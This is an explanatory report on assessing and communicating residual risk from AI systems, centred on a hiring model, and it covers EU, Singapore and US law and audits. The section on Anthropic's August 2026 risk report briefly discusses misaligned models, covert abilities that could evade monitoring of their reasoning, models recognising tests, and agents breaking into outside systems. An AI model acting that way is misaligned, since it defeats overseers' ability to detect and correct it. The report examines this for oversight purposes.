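Consultation would give applicants some say. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate". The European Parliament wanted Article 9 of the AI Act to require developers to involve experts and outside stakeholders in reducing risks where relevant, but the final text leaves this out. Consultation can reveal hazards that a company missed, but the people consulted can't refuse the risk unless they have a veto. For example, welfare recipients in Amsterdam got the model changed but could not stop the pilot.

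Someone independent could also sign off on the residual risk. AI Verify's governance committee may include people who didn't build the system, which helps if they can delay a launch without damaging their careers, but they still work for the company that benefits from the system. Outsiders are more independent but may examine the wrong question. Amsterdam's model had three outside approvals before its disappointing pilot.

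Legal limits are the strongest protection because a company can't weigh them against its costs. The AI Act bans certain uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. In hiring, equality law prohibits discrimination however small the company thinks the risk is. But legislators can only set limits for harms they have anticipated, and many harms fall outside those limits. If the CV model overlooks qualifications at random, without disadvantaging any protected group, neither equality law nor the AI Act sets a maximum number of applicants it may wrongly reject. The companies must choose that number themselves, and Article 9 gives the applicants no part in the choice.

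## How is residual risk communicated to those who rely on the system?

People who live or work with the remaining risk rely on what the software firm and the retailer choose to write down about it. What each reader needs to know depends on what they can do:

| Reader | What they can decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's management | Whether to launch, pause or pay for another control | Expected harm per year, how uncertain it is, and how it compares with the risk tolerance |
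| The retailer as a buyer | Whether the model suits its applicants | Test results by group, test conditions, known weak spots |
| Recruiters, who use the model | When to overrule it | Which kinds of application it gets wrong |
| Applicants | Whether to complain or ask for a second look | That software was involved, how it errs, whom to contact and by when |
| The public | Whether to press for changes | Overall results that they can compare over time and between systems |

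No single document suits all five. An error rate averaged over all applications helps management decide whether to pay for another control, but it doesn't help a recruiter looking at a badly scanned CV.

### What stays inside the company, and what the buyer gets

A company's own risk register usually gives the most detailed account of residual risk, but outsiders seldom see it. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* accepts an internal document as sufficient evidence on residual risk, though other items encourage publication. One recommends that companies report their risk assessment and red-teaming results to users and authorities, while protecting intellectual property. Another recommends a public system card where the public interest warrants it or where a card would help build trust. Companies that publish cards to build trust have an obvious incentive to start with the systems that performed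 well.

Under the EU AI Act, the software firm will have to give the retailer instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the current text, lists the contents. For the ranking model, they would include:

- the model's intended purpose
- the accuracy the firm measured, the accuracy the retailer can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it
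- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- "when appropriate", the model's performance for particular groups
- the measures for human oversight
- the model's expected lifetime, its maintenance, and any changes the firm has planned in advance

Expected accuracy is probably the most useful item, because it is a forecast. If a firm tested only typed CVs and knows that many of the retailer's are scanned, it can't simply give its test score as the expected accuracy.

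Article 13 doesn't use the term "residual risk", even though Article 9 counts the instructions for use among the measures that reduce it. The firm must describe what could create a risk, but it doesn't have to state how large the remaining risk is, what tolerance it chose, or when its test results go out of date. The firm also judges first whether results for specific groups are "appropriate" to include, though it would struggle to justify leaving them out for a hiring model.

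The EU has postponed these duties. For employment systems they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. A retailer that buys a model before then can copy the list into its purchase contract.

Applicants don't receive the instructions. Once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer will have to tell them that it uses such a system. If a decision seriously affects an applicant, the retailer will also have to explain, on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises. That explanation concerns one decision, so it need not include how often the model fails people like the applicant. The Act's duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission describes it as covering direct interaction, so it would cover a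 chatbot on the retailer's careers page but not a ranking model that applicants never see.

### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people. A system card does the same for a whole product, including its filters and other safeguards. Developers usually publish both, so these are the documents journalists and researchers are most likely to read.

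Developers often leave information about risk out of model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most described the model's training, but fewer than a fifth had a section on its limitations.

Large companies do not reliably communicate risk better. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had also changed the indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This wide spread suggests that secrecy is more a choice than a technical necessity. Disclosure was lower still for AI agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues found that the developers of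 25 out of 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests.

These studies measure whether information is present, not whether it is correct or usable. A developer could disclose a serious fault, do nothing about it, and still score well.

### Singapore's chatbot infocard

Baker McKenzie's *New transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports that IMDA published guidelines on 20 July 2026 for a simpler document aimed at consumers. The chatbot infocard is a single page, document or pop-up that covers what a chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report problems. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo compared it to a medicine label. The guidelines are voluntary. Google, Meta, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines are among the companies due to publish cards within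 a year, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*.

IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* ask for at least one "substantive disclosure" in each of the four areas, meaning a specific statement that users can act on. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors, and that users should verify its answers before important decisions, meets this standard, while "We take safety seriously" does not. The guidelines also ask for a short safety statement and a link to the card before the first conversation, in language that a secondary school student could follow.

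This is a clear improvement on a privacy policy that few people read, but the comparison with medicine is too generous, because a European medicine leaflet also states how often each side effect occurs. IMDA suggests that companies describe the residual risks and how they know their safeguards work, but says they "need not publish numerical scores". A card can therefore meet the minimum without indicating whether the chatbot is wrong once in 10 answers or once in 10,000.

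IMDA advises companies to update the card after a significant change, such as a different underlying model, new features or widespread use for a risky purpose the company hadn't planned. A minor upgrade that doesn't significantly change capabilities or safeguards may not need an update. That is reasonable, but a company has to test the new version to know that an upgrade is minor. A company that builds on another firm's model also doesn't have to vouch for that firm's internal safety tests, so the card may omit the component most likely to cause errors.

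The retailer's ranking model falls outside the guidelines, because applicants don't converse with it.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes much longer documents. Its August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models (roughly, models that act against their developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

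The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the reasoning behind that rating claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to stop. It then divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is

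probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic estimates the terms of this formula in words rather than numbers. For instance, it considers widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it is wrong. It concludes that the overall risk is very low, then raises the rating to "low" because it has become less certain.

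Readers can't reliably combine verbal risk ratings, because they may attach different numbers to the same words. In an invented example, one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and expects safeguards to miss 10% of the harm, while another takes it to mean 10% and expects them to miss half. The first arrives at 0.1% of the potential harm and the second at 5%, which is 50 times as much, though both have read the same sentence correctly. Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its headline ratings are verbal. Nobody has data from which to calculate the probability of an unknown kind of misalignment, and a precise figure might have been worse than an honest verbal rating, but a range would still have given readers more information.

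The wording also makes changes hard to follow. In a February report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, described the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Readers can tell that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another model's system card, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" in the full text.

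The August report communicates its assumptions better. The main one is that current models lack strong covert abilities, meaning they can't do complicated harmful work without leaving signs in their written reasoning or their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. Few corporate risk statements show sceptical readers where to look in this way. thezvi accepts the assumption for now but objects that much of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert abilities might recognise.

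A reader who sees only the word "low" could easily miss how narrow the scope is. The misalignment rating excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so it does not address a customer's worry that a careless agent will delete files. It also covers only present models. Offensive hacking has no chapter or rating, although rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies it as the biggest driver of change in the document.

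Anthropic also disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk in February, and it has since revised that rating. Any estimate of residual risk assumes that certain controls are working, so the statement should name those controls and give the date they were last checked.

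The report covers events up to 15 July, so it could be accurate as of that date but outdated by the time people read it. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts for break-ins to outside systems on 23 July, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, and the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows it to redact details to protect, for example, its training methods and the organisations it works with. The contents page of the February edition of its *Risk Report* lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't even tell what it is about. An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can partly make up for this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had such access when it examined the February chapter on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks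 from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its risk rating of "very low", though the rating itself could still be right. Nobody had requested an outside review of the August report when Anthropic published it.

### How people read words like "low"

Research on medicines shows how badly verbal ratings can fail. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told 120 patients taking statins about a side effect, using either a standard word or a number, and asked how likely it was:

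| Side effect | Actual frequency | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34% | 8% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2% |

Patients who read that a risk was "rare" overestimated it by a factor of about 450. Patients who were given numbers made much closer estimates, though still not accurate ones. These overestimates worked against the manufacturer, so a company that calls a risk "low" to sound reassuring may frighten some readers and falsely reassure others.

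Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found a similar problem with climate reports. They gave people in 24 countries sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns each of its probability words a numerical range. Readers interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside each word brought their interpretations closer to the panel's in all 17 languages studied.

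Neither study involved AI, and "low residual risk of bias" is vaguer than anything the participants read. "Rare" at least refers to how often something happens, while "low" could refer to the number of people harmed, the size of the gap between groups, or the company's chance of being sued.

### Rewriting "low residual risk of bias"

Suppose the software firm's report on the ranking model contains only that phrase. A usable statement would look more like this, with every figure invented:

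| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm | The model holds back some suitable applicants, and a larger share of women than men |
| Who is exposed | About 20,000 suitable women a year who apply for shop jobs |
| Size | The model put forward 76% of suitable women and 80% of suitable men. At that rate, it holds back about 800 more women a year than it would if it treated them like the men |
| Certainty | The test included 1,000 suitable applicants of each sex. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, or from about 80 to 1,500 women a year |
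| Conditions | Version 2.3, typed CVs in English, the current shortlisting threshold |
| Not tested | Age, disability, ethnicity, combinations of these, scanned CVs, and whether the people who labelled the test data undervalued women |
| What to do | Recruiters read all scanned CVs and a random 5% of the applications held back. The head of recruitment reviews the results every quarter and can pause the model |
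| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, the threshold or the mix of applicants changes |

The longer version can change the decision because it shows management a choice that the one-word version leaves out. Suppose the retailer's tolerance is a gap of 5 points. The measured gap of 4 is within it, which is presumably why somebody rated the risk "low", but the interval extends to 7.6, so the test hasn't shown that the model meets the limit. Management can pay for a bigger test, accept the uncertainty openly, or add a control.

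Applicants need much less:

> Software helps us decide which applications a recruiter reads. In our tests it missed 24 of every 100 suitable women and 20 of every 100 suitable men. We have not tested it for age, disability or ethnicity. If we turn you down, you can ask within 30 days for a recruiter to read your application.

This leaves out the interval because an applicant would do the same thing whether the gap was 2 points or 6. It still mentions the untested groups because a disabled applicant might have a good reason to ask for a second look.

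### Whether labels and warnings change what people do

Labels tend to have small effects. A Cochrane review by Clarke and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of calorie labels on menus and food products and found that people chose about 1.8% fewer calories, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. That reduction may be worthwhile across a population, but it is too small to rely on to protect a particular diner.

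Warnings about AI can also make people distrust good answers along with bad ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, then see a language model's advice and answer again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw different kinds of caution. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

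Warnings may work better if they concern a specific answer. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When an answer from the engine began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The benefit presumably depends on such phrases appearing when the engine is more likely to be wrong.

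For the retailer, this suggests that a flag on each scanned CV would help recruiters more than a general warning in the manual. It also calls for caution about the infocard, which users may read once and forget. IMDA chose its four topics after interviewing local chatbot users, but the guidelines cite no experiment on whether a card changes how people use a chatbot. Companies introducing cards could test this cheaply by showing different versions to different users.

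### Whether a disclaimer shifts the blame

Critics argue that disclaimers shift responsibility to the person least able to bear it. IMDA lends this some support by listing "end-user responsibility" among the benefits of transparency, but it also makes the chatbot's owner responsible for assessing and reducing risks before launch.

The charge is fair when the reader can't follow the advice. Suppose the developer of the CV-reading model warns the retailer to verify every recommendation. At three minutes each, checking 200,000 recommendations a year takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time recruiters. If the retailer bought the model to save those hours, both companies know that nobody will check, so the warning protects the developer but not the applicants.

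Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice too little and made less accurate estimates than those who were not told about the conflict.

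Disclosing a risk is better than silence for anyone who can act on the information. A retailer that doesn't know about the scanned CVs can't have recruiters read them. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning only because Anthropic had written it down. thezvi was sceptical of risk reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. But Anthropic's disclosure about its filters became a headline, while a competitor with the same gap and no report would have had no bad press. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises companies that disclose honestly, which is a good argument for making at least a minimum compulsory.

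Both sides have a point, and Article 9 of the AI Act partly reconciles them by putting feasible repairs before warnings. The remaining practical test for each warning is whether its reader has the time, skill and authority to act on it.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information about their systems. IMDA accepts that too much detail about a system's weaknesses can help attackers, and that owners need not reveal proprietary designs. For the ranking model, publishing the exact phrases that raise a score would let applicants copy them into their CVs.

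These reasons apply mostly to how a system works and rarely justify hiding how often it fails, because an attacker can't do much with the fact that the model missed 24% of suitable women. IMDA makes a similar distinction for trade secrets. It says a company should explain what protections it has and how effective they have been, but can leave out how it built them. If a result is sensitive, the company can still say that it has withheld something, on what subject and why, and let an outside reviewer see the result.

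Fear of litigation is a harder objection to answer. A rejected applicant's lawyer can start building a case from a published gap of 4 points, but not from the phrase "low residual risk of bias", so some companies try to keep their bias tests under legal privilege. The vague phrase is therefore safer for the company in the short run, but it harms applicants who never learn that they had a reason to ask for a second look.

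## Does passing an assessment mean that the law has been obeyed?

Suppose the retailer completes its AI Verify assessment of the ranking model, and the gap between men and women falls within its own limit. A woman whom the model held back then sues for sex discrimination. Whether the assessment helps the retailer depends on the law she sues under, because legislators have given assessments at least four different legal effects:

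| Effect | What the company gains | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the discrimination claim goes ahead as if nobody had tested the system | New York City's Local Law 144 |
| Evidence of care | A court may count good testing in the company's favour, or poor testing against it | California's employment regulations |
| Presumption of conformity | The regulator treats the system as meeting a requirement unless someone shows otherwise | The EU AI Act |
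| Defence or safe harbour | The company escapes liability if it proves certain facts | Texas's AI act |

Each effect applies only under the law that creates it. A developer could have a presumption under the AI Act and still lose a discrimination case, because the Act's recitals state that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. None of the laws in the table names AI Verify, so the retailer's report would usually be evidence at most.

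### What New York's bias audit measures

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the City Council passed as *Int. No. 1894-A*, an employer may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

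The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

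The median may be far from the cutoff score for an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retailer and 500 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the retailer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and the auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

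Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 450/1,400 and their impact ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21.

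Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation gives the range of possible results. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge different jobs as well, because employment standards already look at each position separately. Merging can hide a disparity if men and women apply for different jobs, as in this invented example:

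| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 200 of 400 (50%) | 216 of 600 (36%) | 0.72 |
| Buyer | 120 of 600 (20%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 272 of 1,000 (27%) | 0.85 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job but passes when the auditor combines the two, because more women applied for the job that was easier to get.

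When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined relied on fake applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

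Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results whatever the result, but it doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply. The law also preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission. A published audit therefore doesn't establish that a tool is legal, although some companies have presented it that way. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

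### How many employers comply

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

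We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two retailers could use the same ranking model, and only one of them would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight each gives the score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops and warehouses.

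Employers may also publish only favourable results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can be rational because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or about $547,500 a year, while a low impact ratio on a public website could help a plaintiff win much more.

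Gerchick and colleagues analysed a larger collection of audits and found that 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which suggests that employers do publish some unfavourable results. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. All 32 companies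 had published audits, so publishing one did not show that a company had complied even with Local Law 144.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two about hiring tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

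Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the department now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In May a council member proposed a city office for AI complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the bias audit.

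### Why a fairness metric and a court can disagree

Even with a thorough audit and complete data for each job, an employer would not know whether its tool discriminates unlawfully, because courts consider questions that no fairness metric covers.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on employment discrimination, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. A disparate-impact case has up to three stages:

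1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

A fairness metric is relevant mainly to stage 1, and it isn't decisive there. Suppose a model selects 30% of 5,000 men and 26% of 5,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is about 4.5 standard errors. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance, so an applicant could use these figures to support a claim.

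A practice that fails the metric can still be lawful at stage 2. A lifting test for warehouse workers might select half as many women as men, but an employer could defend it if the job requires lifting that weight. The retailer's ranking model would be harder to justify, because the retailer would need evidence that a higher score predicts better work in the shop. AI Verify doesn't test for that unless the retailer makes the claim.

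The developer's old test results matter at stage 3. If the software firm tried five versions of the model and one was just as accurate with half the gap, an applicant could point to that version as the alternative. If the retailer had never heard of that version, it could argue that it had not refused it. But once the retailer knows about it, keeping the worse version becomes hard to defend.

Equal overall results between groups also don't protect an employer from claims by individuals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam to decide which employees it would consider for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed the Black employees who had failed the exam to sue, because Title VII protects individuals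 and the exam had denied them an equal opportunity to compete. An auditor who measured only the final promotions would have missed the gap in pass rates.

Correcting a poor fairness metric can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had passed at a much higher rate. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and of Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. A US retailer that set a lower threshold for women to equalise its selection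 rates could therefore break the law while improving its fairness metric.

EU law reaches similar results with different rules. A neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directives set no numerical threshold. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), the European Court of Justice held that an employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate, because women earned less on average and the system was so opaque that employees could not tell how their pay was set. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking model whose scores the retailer can't explain.

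### The federal retreat and what plaintiffs can still do

US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

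A memo can't repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. An applicant can still file a complaint with the commission, obtain a notice of her right to sue and go to court herself, but she has to do so without the commission's investigators. She knows only that she was rejected, and she needs data on thousands of other applicants to show a pattern. Class actions can spread the cost, and in *Mobley v. Workday* job seekers are suing a maker of hiring software instead of the employers who use it.

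State law also remains in force. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer that scraps its bias tests because federal agencies have lost interest would still face private plaintiffs and state regulators, with less evidence for its defence.

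### California: testing as evidence

Since October 2025, California regulations have made anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant to discrimination claims over automated hiring systems and to the employer's defence. Relevant factors include the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did in response. The regulations do not specify how much weight any of this should carry, and an employer with excellent tests can still lose.

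The list works fairly well as a critique of a completed AI Verify report. Suppose the retailer tested its ranking model for gender a year ago and a 58-year-old man now sues for age discrimination. The test is out of scope because it didn't include age, and it may be out of date if the developer has changed the model. It would be more relevant to a woman's claim of sex discrimination. The retailer could present the test as evidence of care if it showed a gap of 4 points and the retailer had recruiters reread a sample of rejected applications. If it showed a gap of 15 points and the retailer launched the model anyway, the woman's lawyer would probably use the test as the first piece of evidence against the retailer.

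Employers have to keep the data from such systems for four years. Regulators are paying closer attention, as PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July.

### How a developer approves its own system in the EU

Before it sells a high-risk system, a developer must complete a conformity assessment. Many people would expect an outside inspector to do this. For hiring systems, though, Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes "internal control", in which the developer does the checking itself. Annex VI sets out the procedure. The software firm that made the retailer's ranking model would have to:

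1. verify that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets Article 17 of the Act
2. examine its own technical documentation to assess whether the model meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and so on
3. verify that the way it designed the model, and its plan for monitoring the model after launch, match that documentation

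The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (also found on toys and electrical goods) and registers the model in an EU database. If it later makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment, unless it planned and assessed the change in advance.

Under the Act, developers of biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant official standards in full. Otherwise an outside body has to assess the system.

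In internal control, as in AI Verify, a company compares its own system with a list and relies heavily on its own documents. Unlike AI Verify, internal control makes the firm legally responsible for meeting the Act's requirements once it signs the declaration. The firm must keep the declaration for ten years, and a regulator can demand the documentation and penalise the firm if the declaration is wrong. A CE mark on a hiring model therefore shows that its developer has made a legally binding claim, but not that anyone else has checked it.

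There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because few outside bodies have experience assessing hiring models, and compulsory inspection would delay products and cost small firms a lot. But the firm has an incentive to find that it complies, and the regulator may not look at the file until someone complains.

### What a harmonised standard adds

The AI Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the Act, but only to the requirements the standard covers.

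Suppose such a standard one day described how to test a hiring model for bias. A firm that followed it could show the regulator its test records, and the regulator would presume that the firm had met the corresponding requirement. The regulator could rebut this presumption by showing that the model failed the requirement anyway. The standards are voluntary, so a firm could also comply by using its own method, but it would have to explain why that method was good enough.

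No such standard on bias is available yet. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then the Commission had recognised only one, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this standard was designed to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A firm that follows it can presume that its procedures are adequate, but not that its model is accurate or that the residual risk is acceptable under Article 9. ISO/IEC 42001, an older and better-known international standard for managing AI, gives no presumption because the Commission's AI Office considered it not fully aligned with the Act.

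The timing of EN 18286 shows how easily a company could claim too much. On 30 July, the European standards bodies announced its publication in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A week earlier, BSI, the British standards body, had advertised it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). But the presumption applies only once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, and EN 18286 did not take effect as a harmonised standard until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A developer that relied on the advertisement in August would have had a useful standard but could not yet have claimed the presumption.

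The delays helped to change the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. If the remaining standards are late again, the software firm will have to sign its declaration in December 2027 without them.

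Even if a high-risk system complies with the Act, a regulator may find that it presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. Under Article 82, the regulator must then require the company responsible to remove that risk, and can set a deadline. Suppose the ranking model meets every requirement, but regulators discover that it rejects nearly everyone who took several years off to care for a relative. They could order the firm to correct it without showing that the firm had done anything wrong.

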